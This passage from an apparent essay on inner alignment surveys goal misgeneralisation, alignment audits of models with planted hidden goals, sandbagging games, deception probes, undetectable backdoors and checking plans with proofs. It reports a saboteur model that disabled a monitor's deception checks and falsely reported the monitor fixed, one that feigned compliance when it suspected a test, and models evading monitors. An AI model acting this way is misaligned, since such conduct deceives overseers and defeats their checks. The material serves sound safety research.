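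Strict proofs fail more safely than heuristic estimates. When Gross and colleagues had no explanation for some part of a model, their bound became useless but remained true. A heuristic estimate can be precise and plausible but badly wrong.

### The part that nobody has explained

All these methods leave part of the network unexplained, and that part could contain an optimiser. Palumbo and colleagues set aside 478 of the 512 neurons in one layer because they barely affected the answer. The Sokoban network still has 21 unlabelled channels. Explaining most of a network is little reassurance by itself, because the rest could still contain an optimiser as small as the route planner, which needed only twelve units.

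The influence of the unexplained part matters more than its size. Hadad and colleagues' $\delta$ measures that influence directly, though only near particular images. If a verifier could prove a similar bound for a language model, the unexplained part could change the model's choice of word only where the leading options were nearly tied. Even so, if 1% of the choices in a 1,000-word text were near-ties between two words, the unexplained part could determine which of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, texts the model produced. An agent that ran for millions of steps would face far more such choices.

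*The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* holds that guarantees should be local and partial. The evidence so far favours this view, since researchers have come close to complete explanations only for very small networks. A local guarantee might cover one kind of harmful output on one set of inputs. It would require a proof that the explained part of the network never produces that output and that the unexplained part has too little influence to change the result. Nobody would need to understand everything else the network can do. However, the guarantee could not show that the network contains no optimiser, because search machinery that does not affect the output on those inputs might still control it on others.

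## Finding out what a model is pursuing

Even someone who understands how a network plans may not know what it is planning for. The Sokoban network, for example, might be pushing boxes onto targets or onto red squares. A verifier can only check an objective that somebody has already proposed, so researchers have mostly looked for objectives by experiment.

### Getting the coin or running right

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The paper's best-known agent plays CoinRun, a platform game. It starts at the left end of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. In training, the coin was always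 at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

At least three objectives fit this training equally well: get the coin, reach the end wall, or keep moving right. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, which is evidence against the first objective. They then let the agent pass through the end wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, which is evidence against the second. The third objective fits both results, but so does "get as far as possible from the starting point". Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives might explain the behaviour, and say that finding one plausible wrong objective is enough for their purposes.

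An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training largely solves this problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent improved greatly when just 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But both groups knew which objectives they needed to tell apart. A developer who had never thought of "move right" as a possible objective would have had no particular reason to move the coin.

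### Pursuing a goal without searching

The CoinRun result does not show that the agent is a mesa-optimiser, and Langosco and colleagues say so. An agent following a rule such as "hold right, and jump if something is in the way" would also go past the coin, without comparing any plans.

Their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation doesn't require search either. It compares two explanations of an agent's path, $\tau$. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward, and the other is that it was a "device" following a fixed rule. If both are equally likely beforehand, the probability of the first is

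$$p(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

On a small grid, one simulated agent reliably walked to where the goal used to be. Its path was about eight million times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. Another agent got stuck when it started somewhere new, and the probability that it was pursuing a goal was only about 7%. Like MEG, this method measures only behaviour.

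The CoinRun agent also shows that inspecting a model's internals can mislead. It was trained with an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest next to the end wall, and a coin's presence had no discernible effect on them. Someone who treated the critic as the agent's objective would have expected the agent to stop at the wall, but the actor ran straight through.

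### The 2025 auditing game

An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unintended goals in a model. Auditors talk to the model, look for odd patterns in its answers, and may also search its training data or examine its activations. From this evidence they guess the model's objective, then test the guess on new prompts. Auditors can't easily tell how well this works on an ordinary model, because nobody already knows what its goals are.

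In 2025, Anthropic gave four human teams a model in which its researchers had deliberately planted an objective: to please reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. Anthropic's researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that end with film recommendations. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and conceal its reason for doing so, and finally to resist questions designed to make it reveal that reason.

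The researchers left five biases out of the second stage. A model with the general objective should exploit those five anyway, whereas one that had only learned a set of habits should not. In the replication, which used an openly available model, one training method produced a model that also exploited the omitted biases, while another method generalised less well. Leaving out some biases is a good way to tell an objective from a set of habits, but it doesn't show that the model searches for ways to achieve the objective.

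*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Some techniques worked by taking the model out of its role as an assistant. The model revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples when the researchers had it write the next user message, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a text about an assistant that behaved strangely. Neither technique worked on the replicated model after its training in concealment.

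Anthropic later gave the same game to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and that combining many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Single agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to success. Success rates may be lower on other models, because Anthropic also used this game while developing the agents.

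In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used an interpretability tool called a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into simpler features. They found one feature that was active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether it was quoting a country's population or telling people to vote. The feature was also active on the invented documents and on unrelated text about chemistry. They don't know whether it would have helped a team that had not already been told the answer.

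### Newer audits and their false alarms

*AuditBench* extends the idea to 56 models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained each into a model in four ways. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

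| Tools available, besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts for writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings that the model's answer must start with | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

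The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders helped with some models. For one that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16 by drawing the agent's attention to features about AI policy. But the agent often failed even when it had relevant evidence. With a model that cheated on programming tests, the tool showed features related to competitive programming, yet the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty hindered the agent because it often made them admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

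These success rates do not measure false alarms, since an agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. All 56 models also had a hidden behaviour. An auditor deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know how often the same tools would falsely indicate a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators, in which one team prepared five models for another team to judge. Two were sandbagging, meaning they hid their real abilities in tests, and three were benign. The first team gave some models distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. After 160 hours, the auditors had found one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three benign models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they still classified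 only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe an audit at Anthropic in which a human auditor examined three models trained to sabotage the company and two benign ones. The auditing tool Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts of each model in invented situations. The auditor used these to identify all five models correctly in two hours. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, disabled the checks for deception and reported that the monitor was fixed.

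Petri's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri usually detected the sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of them. For example, a model that scores 2 for bad behaviour in 99% of transcripts and 10 in the rest has an average of only 2.08.

The two games differ mainly in how hard the models were to catch. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide or give the benign models habits meant to cause confusion. Their result is good evidence that an audit would catch a model that sabotages openly. The sandbagging game is closer to the problem of deceptive alignment, although people had taught its models how to hide, so the models did not have to work it out themselves.

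### Reading deception from activations

A linear probe could in principle avoid the need to catch a model in the act. The probe takes a list of activations, $a$, and computes

$$s = w \cdot a + b.$$

Researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $s$ is high on deceptive examples and low on honest ones. They often report the probe's performance as an AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

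Probes usually score very well on examples like those used in training and much less reliably elsewhere. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five probes, three of which perfectly separated honest from deceptive examples when the examples were familiar. On two unfamiliar sets combined, the best probe scored 0.722. Most probes did very well on one of these sets, in which the honest and deceptive examples contained the same answers and differed only in the instructions given to the model. On the other, a role-playing set where the answers themselves were deceptive, no probe scored above 0.706.

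A high score on identical answers may therefore show only that the probe detects the effects of being told to deceive. A mesa-optimiser that deceives to serve its own objective would have received no such instruction. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, interpret similar probes more favourably, as detecting an intent to deceive. But they found that the choice of training instructions explained about 70% of the variation in the probes' performance, and that probes sometimes flag innocent answers. Matching each probe to one kind of deception worked much better than using a single probe for everything, which helps an organisation that knows what kind of deception it is looking for.

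Some of the probes' fragility comes from narrow training data, which researchers can fix. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that training probes on text in varied styles raised their average AUROC on unseen styles to about 0.98. In the sandbagging game, probes gave more useful evidence than conversation did. However, the distracting habits caused false alarms, and the auditors struggled to decide how far to trust the scores.

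Even a good probe can produce too many false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a model gives a million answers, ten of them deceptive, and the probe catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Someone would then have to find the ten deceptive answers among about 10,000 false alarms.

A probe for deception doesn't reveal why a model is being deceptive. It also has nothing to detect if a misaligned model answers honestly because honesty serves its purposes at the time. Researchers would need examples of a particular objective to train a probe for it, and they cannot collect examples of an objective nobody has thought of.

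### Planted objectives and objectives that training finds

Nearly all of these audits used models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, so they may not show how well audits would work on an objective that arose by accident. *AuditBench* found that the same 14 behaviours were much harder to detect after some kinds of training than others. Averaged over the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. If success depends this much on how a behaviour was planted, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to behaviour that nobody planted.

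Tests on deliberately trained models could overestimate or underestimate how easy real misalignment is to detect. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note that brief additional training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, which may make planted behaviours unusually easy to find. Taylor and colleagues think that real sandbagging models might be easier to catch than their test models if the real ones had to reason about their strategy, or harder if they adapted to the auditors' methods. A forum post, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, recommends making test models in roughly the way that real misalignment might arise, which should make their internal representations more similar to those of a real misaligned model.

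Accidental objectives may also be hard to put into words. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests, each of which needed a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it did not need. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Saying that the agent pursues keys would not have predicted its behaviour with the pictures, though an auditor might reasonably describe it that way. When researchers plant an objective, they usually start with a sentence describing it, which auditors can then try to find.

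### Recognising tests and hiding reasoning

An audit is much less informative if the model can tell it is being audited. In one transcript from the sabotage experiment, someone pressed a saboteur to release another AI model without permission. In its written reasoning, the saboteur mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether the situation was a test. It reasoned that if so, refusing might win it trust and more freedom for sabotage later, and it refused. The auditor could read this reasoning, but without that evidence, the saboteur would have seemed to be following the rules.

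Researchers can make tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how easily Petri's transcripts can be distinguished from real use. The transcripts initially scored 4.6% for realism, and 32.8% after the researchers gave Petri real instructions, tools and code. The models they tested cheated about as often as before, which suggests that the unrealistic tests had not been hiding much of their cheating. A model that was deliberately waiting for a sign that testing was over might react differently.

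Written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable source of evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. It concluded that auditors need methods that do not depend on what a model writes about its own thinking.

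OpenAI stresses that these failures mostly occurred when it had asked the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but Astra is also better at avoiding detection. To the extent that flags depend on reading the model's reasoning, better concealment would also reduce their number.

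Future model designs may make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run some of the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation between written words. Several safety experts told the magazine they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

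### Behaviour that no efficient search can find

Better tools would improve these audits, but some networks can contain backdoors that no efficient audit could find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets somebody with a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering the input. In their example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The company can then sell customers a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

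Someone can add a backdoor to any classifier by using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered network behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. An auditor who can only try inputs has no practical way to find one on which the altered network differs from the original.

Another construction hides the backdoor from an auditor who can read all the weights and the training data. Let $h$ be an honestly trained network and $\tilde{h}$ one with a backdoor. For every efficient test $T$ that answers 0 or 1,

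$$\left| \Pr[T(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[T(h) = 1] \right|$$

is negligible, so no such test does meaningfully better than guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of network, including one with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm starts from. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, some of which cryptographers already rely on, have no efficient solution.

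Hidden backdoors also limit what a verifier can prove. Suppose an honest training method always produces networks whose labels stay the same under small changes to the input. A dishonest version produces networks that no efficient test can distinguish from the honest ones, but in which a small change to any input can alter its label. A sound verifier never certifies the dishonest networks as robust. If it is also efficient, it must return "unknown" for almost all the honest ones, because certifying them more often would distinguish the two kinds. A verifier with exponentially more time could still find the difference.

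The theorem concerns networks that somebody built to deceive. Ordinary gradient descent has no secret key and nobody choosing its random numbers to hide something, so the theorem gives no reason to think that ordinary training would hide a mesa-optimiser this well. It does rule out an efficient method that can clear every possible network. The distinction between planted and accidental behaviour may become less clear. Treutlein and colleagues point out that Anthropic already uses Claude models to generate training data and write research code for their successors. A misaligned model with enough control over that process might be able to plant behaviour in a successor.

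*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that some ways of planting behaviour cannot hide it as well. Suppose an attacker can influence training only by labelling examples according to whether they contain the trigger. If training on those examples installs the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training to obtain a model that recognises the trigger. The attacker therefore cannot install a trigger that is too complicated to learn this way. Experiments on four language models supported this: the attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

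This does not contradict the earlier theorem, because the attackers in that theorem use the random numbers or the weights instead of the labels. It also offers limited help with a hidden mesa-optimiser, because the defender needs a representative set of inputs that trigger the behaviour, and others that do not. An auditor with such a set would already have found the behaviour.

### Removing behaviour without finding it

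Developers may not need to find a hidden behaviour to remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input before it reaches the network. If a secret change to the last digits of a loan application triggers approval, for example, scrambling those digits should prevent it. The defence requires a limit on how large the secret change can be, and an attacker who knows what noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that their signature-based backdoors can survive gradient descent, so further training might not remove them.

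Removal worked better in the sandbagging game. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model on that test. It sometimes improved benign models too, so it did not reliably show which models had been sandbagging. This matters little to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do. However, training on other tests did not remove the sandbagging. The method therefore needs at least one example of the right behaviour on the task itself, which may be hard to provide for a harmful objective that appears only in unforeseen situations.

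### How much a failed search shows

If an audit finds a hidden objective, auditors can check the finding by predicting what the model will do on new prompts. A few surprising predictions that come true are strong evidence that the model pursues that objective, even if the first clue came from an unreliable tool. As CoinRun shows, they are not necessarily evidence about whether the model searches.

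A failed audit is much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an audit would find one 22% of the time, about the average for the hardest models in *AuditBench*. If the audit finds nothing, and never raises false alarms, the chance of a hidden objective becomes

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.78}{0.1 \times 0.78 + 0.9} \approx 8\%.$$

With a 58% detection rate, it would fall to about 4.5%. Ten independent audits at the lower rate would bring it below 1%, but real audits are rarely independent. For example, one *AuditBench* model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An agent limited to ordinary conversation rarely discovered this, and repeating such conversations would probably not have helped much. The detection rate for a real mesa-optimiser is also unknown, and it would be lowest for models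 whose objectives are best hidden.

A proof about a specified harm does not have this weakness, but an audit can discover an objective that nobody had in mind. Audits are also easier to misuse. If developers retrain every model that fails an audit until one passes, they will remove some bad objectives but also select for any that the audit cannot detect.

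## Preventing inner optimisers, or making them harmless

An audit can miss a hidden objective, and verifiers lack a definition of an optimiser that would let them prove a network contains none. Developers might do better to make inner optimisers less likely to arise, or limit the damage one could do. They can change what training selects, restrict how much computation a network does before it answers, or leave the network unverified and check every plan it proposes.

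### Would the smallest circuit contain an optimiser?

In 2018 Paul Christiano asked in *Open question* whether selecting for efficient computation would prevent inner optimisers. He considered Boolean circuits, which are sets of AND, OR and NOT gates connected without loops. He asked whether the circuit with the fewest gates that solves a task well enough could be a "daemon", a system with goals of its own that does the task well only because doing so currently serves those goals.

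He suspected that it could not. A daemon has to work out whether to do the task well, and during training the answer is always yes. Hard-coding that answer gives a smaller circuit that has no way to stop cooperating. Suppose that forecasting the weather takes 1,000 gates, checking whether training is over takes 50, and producing misleading forecasts afterwards takes 300. The daemon needs at least 1,350 gates, while a circuit that only forecasts the weather needs 1,000 and does equally well in training.

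Selecting for short programs would not have the same benefit. Many short programs are powerful optimisers with simple objectives, and most simple objectives are not the one the developers intended. Such an optimiser may still score well in training in order to be selected. Checking whether training is over may add little to its code, but it adds computation every time the program runs.

Christiano saw two obstacles to a proof. He had no precise definition of a daemon, and a daemon's parts might be so scrambled that no efficient method could separate the useful computation from the rest. A commenter replied that the proof only needs a smaller circuit to exist, whether or not anyone can find it efficiently. That is correct, but a developer would still have to find the smaller circuit to use it.

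### Hubinger's counterexample

Evan Hubinger, first author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", argued in 2019 that the smallest circuit that solves a set of tasks can be deceptive. In his post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, he assumes that for some set of tasks, this circuit works by searching for a good policy and then running it, and that the policy it finds is deceptive on at least one of the tasks. Each task might be to classify an image according to given training data, with different data for each task.

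Let $R_i(C)$ be the score of circuit $C$ on task $i$, and let $r$ be the average score that the developers require over $k$ tasks. The smallest adequate circuit, $C^*$, solves

$$\min_C |C| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i(C) \ge r,$$

where $|C|$ is the number of gates. Now create one large task that picks one of the $k$ tasks at random and presents it. A circuit's expected score on the large task is the same average as before, so $C^*$ is still the smallest circuit that meets the requirement. By the second assumption, it runs a deceptive policy whenever the large task presents the bad case.

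This can happen because the search that takes the least computation may not find the policy that takes the least computation to run. Suppose a circuit tests every program up to a certain length against the training data. There are about 2 million programs of up to 20 bits and about 2 billion of up to 30 bits. If a deceptive 20-bit program fits the data, and the fastest honest program has 30 bits, a search that stops at 20 bits tests about a thousandth as many programs as one that continues to 30. Limiting the number of gates reduces the computation used in the search, but it doesn't make the search look for policies that take little computation to run. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee".

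A commenter pointed out that the proof doesn't use any facts about deception. Whatever $C^*$ does on one of the separate tasks, it also does on the combined task. The proof is therefore correct but fairly trivial, and the argument depends almost entirely on the two assumptions. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had presented it, and said he had discussed search to explain why the assumptions might hold.

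Another commenter doubted the first assumption, arguing that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write a good policy directly, but the smallest circuit isn't limited by what people know. It could contain a table of finished policies, one for each task, and a switch to select among them. Hubinger replied that the table would grow with every new task, while a learning algorithm would not. If each policy took 10,000 gates and a learning algorithm took 100 million, the algorithm would be smaller once there were more than 10,000 tasks. The commenter accepted that a table would eventually be larger, but still expected a combination of very good rules of thumb to be smaller than a general search. I find this objection hard to dismiss, because showing that search is smallest would require comparing it with every possible set of rules.

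Neither side's argument applies directly to the networks developers train today. Another critic pointed out that gradient descent works on a network of fixed size, so it doesn't favour models that use fewer operations. It tends to favour small weights instead. Christiano had noted that nearly all realistic training methods strongly favour simplicity. Hubinger concluded that penalising computation cannot solve inner alignment by itself, although it might be part of a solution.

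Another suggestion, from a commenter, was to train a model to apply the same penalty to its own internal searches. If people knew that penalised searches were safer, they could give higher ratings to answers produced that way. The commenter was unsure whether this would work, but did not want Hubinger's counterexample to discourage people from trying.

### Training against inputs that nobody can write down

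Developers can also select against bad behaviour directly. In adversarial training, an adversary looks for inputs on which the model misbehaves, and the developers train the model to behave better on them. This fails if the adversary cannot produce the relevant input. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Nobody had published its factors in 2019, when Hubinger discussed the example. A deceptive model could behave well until its input contained the two factors. The model could check for them with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce that input.

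Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary only has to describe an input, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". He called these descriptions pseudo-inputs. The adversary should easily find a pseudo-input on which a bad model misbehaves, and a good model should be able to behave acceptably on all of them. The second condition excludes descriptions like "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", since no model could behave well on such an input.

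Hubinger developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* by taking into account how likely each description is to apply once the model is in use. If $\alpha$ is a description and $x$ is an input from deployment, the training penalty depends on an estimate of

$$\max_\alpha \; \Pr[\alpha(x)] \times \Pr[\text{the model acts unacceptably on } x \mid \alpha(x)].$$

If one input in a million will contain the factors, and the model would misbehave on half of those inputs, this product is one in two million. The product can never exceed the true probability of misbehaviour, so a low value is reassuring only if the adversary has considered the right descriptions. The description "any input at all" would make the product equal the true probability, but someone would then have to estimate that probability without the adversary's help.

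Estimating the second factor is the main difficulty. Nobody can run the model on an input they can't produce, so an overseer has to work out from the model's internals what it would do. The overseer needs to know at least as much about possible triggers as the model does, so Hubinger's overseer is a person who can consult the model, or a more capable system built from it. A misaligned model might give its overseer bad advice, so Hubinger suggests relying on an earlier version that people already trust. If they later find a problem, they can search back through the saved versions for the point where it began and retrain from there. With 1,000 saved versions, about ten checks would be enough if the problem persisted once it appeared.

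An overseer can reject a model simply because it is opaque, but approving one is harder. According to Hubinger, the most critical requirement is that there be a competitive model that the overseer can confirm is acceptable. The overseer would need to see what information about the world the model contains, what its decisions depend on, and what objective any internal search optimises.

Hubinger sketches two ways to make this easier. Developers could build a network with separate parts for its world model, planning and objective, then check that each part does only its own job. Or they could train only a world model and confirm that it has not learned to optimise. Both checks require the ability to recognise optimisation inside a network. Relaxed adversarial training therefore explains how developers could use this ability during training, but not how to get it.

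Without it, developers have to rely on statistics. Suppose a model has the same unknown chance of misbehaving on every input, and that before training all values of this chance seemed equally likely. If the model behaves acceptably $m$ times, the probability of at least one failure in the next $n$ uses is

$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}.$$

After a million acceptable answers, the risk is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses and about 50% over the next million. Even these figures hold only if the model behaves the same way after training as during it, and a deceptive model would not.

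### Disturbing activations instead of inputs

Latent adversarial training is a more practical way to look for failures without producing the inputs that trigger them. Researchers perturb the model's activations and train it to behave well anyway. They hope this will activate hidden failures that the training data has no examples of (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, 2025).

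*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective as

$$\min_\theta \max_\delta \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big).$$

The first layers, $f_\theta$, turn a prompt $x$ into activations. An adversary adds a disturbance $\delta$ to these activations, and the remaining layers, $g_\theta$, produce the answer. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high for answers to which the model assigns a low probability. The adversary chooses $\delta$ to make the harmless answer $y$ less likely and the harmful answer $\tilde{y}$ more likely, while training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to do the opposite. In this implementation, the length of $\delta$ had to be below 6, the adversary took 16 steps to find each disturbance, and training ran for 500 steps.

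Casper and others reported in 2024 that the method made models more robust to new kinds of attack and to planted backdoors. This is useful evidence that developers can weaken a behaviour without knowing what triggers it. It falls well short of a guarantee, because 16 steps may not be enough to find the worst disturbance, and a real trigger may change the activations by more than the limit. Researchers also have to supply examples of harmful answers, so the model might still produce kinds of harm that they left out.

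Reducing the computation this method needs could introduce another gap. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) looks for attacks on a reduced copy of the model that keeps only the neurons with the highest importance scores. This makes sense for common attacks, but a neuron that responds only to a rare trigger might have a low score on ordinary text. The reduced copy would then lack the mechanism the adversary needed to find.

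### Limiting the number of steps

A planner that considers possibilities one after another needs a step for each. A feed-forward network takes a fixed number of steps to produce an output, so its designers can limit this kind of search by using fewer layers. Unlike most internal properties, a limit on the number of steps is easy to prove from the network's components. If one block takes at most 10 sequential steps and the next takes at most 20, together they take at most 30, whatever their weights.

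The string game from the 2019 debate about search, in which a hash function scrambles the string after each of ten turns, shows how much such a limit rules out. The game can be played in only $2^{10}$ (1,024) ways. A wide network could follow all of them at once, applying the hash function ten times in sequence and then comparing the results in ten more rounds. As far as anyone knows, a game of 200 turns would need 200 successive applications, so a network with enough layers for only 100 could not follow even one game to the end. The number of layers therefore limits how far ahead a network can calculate, and their width limits how many alternatives it can compare.

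More predictable problems need fewer steps. Suppose a network starts with a list of which squares on a map are one move apart. It can join pairs of single moves to find all routes of two moves, join those to find routes of four, and so on, covering routes of up to 1,024 moves after ten rounds. This requires an entry for every pair of squares, or a trillion entries for a map with a million squares, but a large enough network could still plan a long route in very few layers.

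Merrill and Sabharwal proved a more general limit in 2023. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only what a fixed-depth circuit can compute using gates that count their inputs. Most computer scientists believe that such circuits cannot solve some problems that ordinary programs solve quickly in many successive steps. The result concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't establish how far a particular network can plan on a realistic input.

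Recent measurements suggest that networks plan a short but useful distance in a single pass. The chess network that Cruz studied appeared to plan up to seven moves ahead, while the language models that Hanna and Ameisen studied rarely appeared to plan several tokens ahead. A strict limit would also remove the benefit that the Sokoban network gained from extra passes before its first move.

The loss for language models would be much greater. They often solve their hardest problems by writing out their reasoning or using tools, and repeated calls can carry out a search that no single call performs. A developer who wanted to limit the whole system would also have to restrict written reasoning, tool use and repeated calls. A compromise would be to allow written reasoning but keep each pass short, so that long plans have to appear in text that people can monitor. GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses looped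 layers, which make each pass longer instead. Astra can also control what it writes, which makes such monitoring less reliable.

When a reader asked whether preventing mesa-optimisers would make systems much less capable, Hubinger called it an open question. But he thought mesa-optimisation was probably inevitable in any general AI that could compete with systems built without the same concern for safety. He therefore recommended assuming that a mesa-optimiser will arise and having a very strong argument that it will be aligned. His prediction is about competition between developers, so it doesn't apply to a narrow system that does its job well without planning.

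Users may also undo the restriction, as Zac Hatfield-Dodds points out in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. If a developer releases a tool that only answers questions, somebody can turn it into an agent with a simple loop that repeatedly asks it for the best next action and sends the answer to a robot.

### Checking the plan instead of the planner

The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal allows for the possibility that a network may contain an optimiser, and relies on checking the network's proposed actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes its three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how actions affect the world. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier proves that an AI system's actions meet the specification according to the world model.

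For a plan $p$, let $W(p)$ be the set of outcomes that the world model allows, and let $S$ be the set of safe outcomes. A strict guarantee is a proof that

$$W(p) \subseteq S.$$

A less demanding guarantee limits the probability of harm:

$$\Pr_W[\text{outcome} \notin S \mid p] \le \varepsilon.$$

An untrusted AI model could receive a task and return a plan with a formal proof that the plan is safe. A small, trusted program would check that every line of the proof follows from the world model, the specification or earlier lines. If the proof passed, the system would carry out the plan. Otherwise it would take a default action that people had already verified.

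Finding a proof can require great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical. Similarly, the factors of RSA-2048 are hard to find but easy to check. This asymmetry helps a deceptive model to hide a trigger, but here it lets a simple program control a much more capable one. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's motives, and a proof that excludes a specified harm need not exclude an optimiser.

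The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) adopted this approach in its Safeguarded AI programme. In the programme's 2024 thesis, Dalrymple calls for a quantified limit on the probability of harm, which doesn't have to be zero. The thesis is a research plan, and the working systems that people cited in debates about the approach that year were much narrower.

ACAS X, which the US aviation authority now uses, helps aircraft avoid collisions. Researchers published a formal verification of it in 2015. They proved results about part of the problem and used simulations to investigate issues that the proofs had raised. They assumed that aircraft respond correctly to instructions and have no mechanical faults. The result is valuable, but the designers of ACAS X could describe the possible actions and dangers in advance, which is much harder to do for a general AI agent.

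### How an optimiser could use the gaps

A small example shows what such a checker can prevent. An AI model controls the heating in a building and has to submit a plan for the next three hours. For each hour it chooses a setting $u$ between 0 and 3. The temperature starts at 19 °C, and the world model predicts that in each hour it will change by

$$u - 1 + w, \qquad -0.5 \le w \le 0.5,$$

where $w$ covers the weather and other small effects. The specification requires the temperature at the end of each hour to be between 17 and 23 °C.

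An ordinary plan might use settings of 2, 1 and 1. The temperature would then be between 19.5 and 20.5 °C after one hour, between 19 and 21 after two, and between 18.5 and 21.5 after three. These ranges prove that the plan is safe according to the world model.

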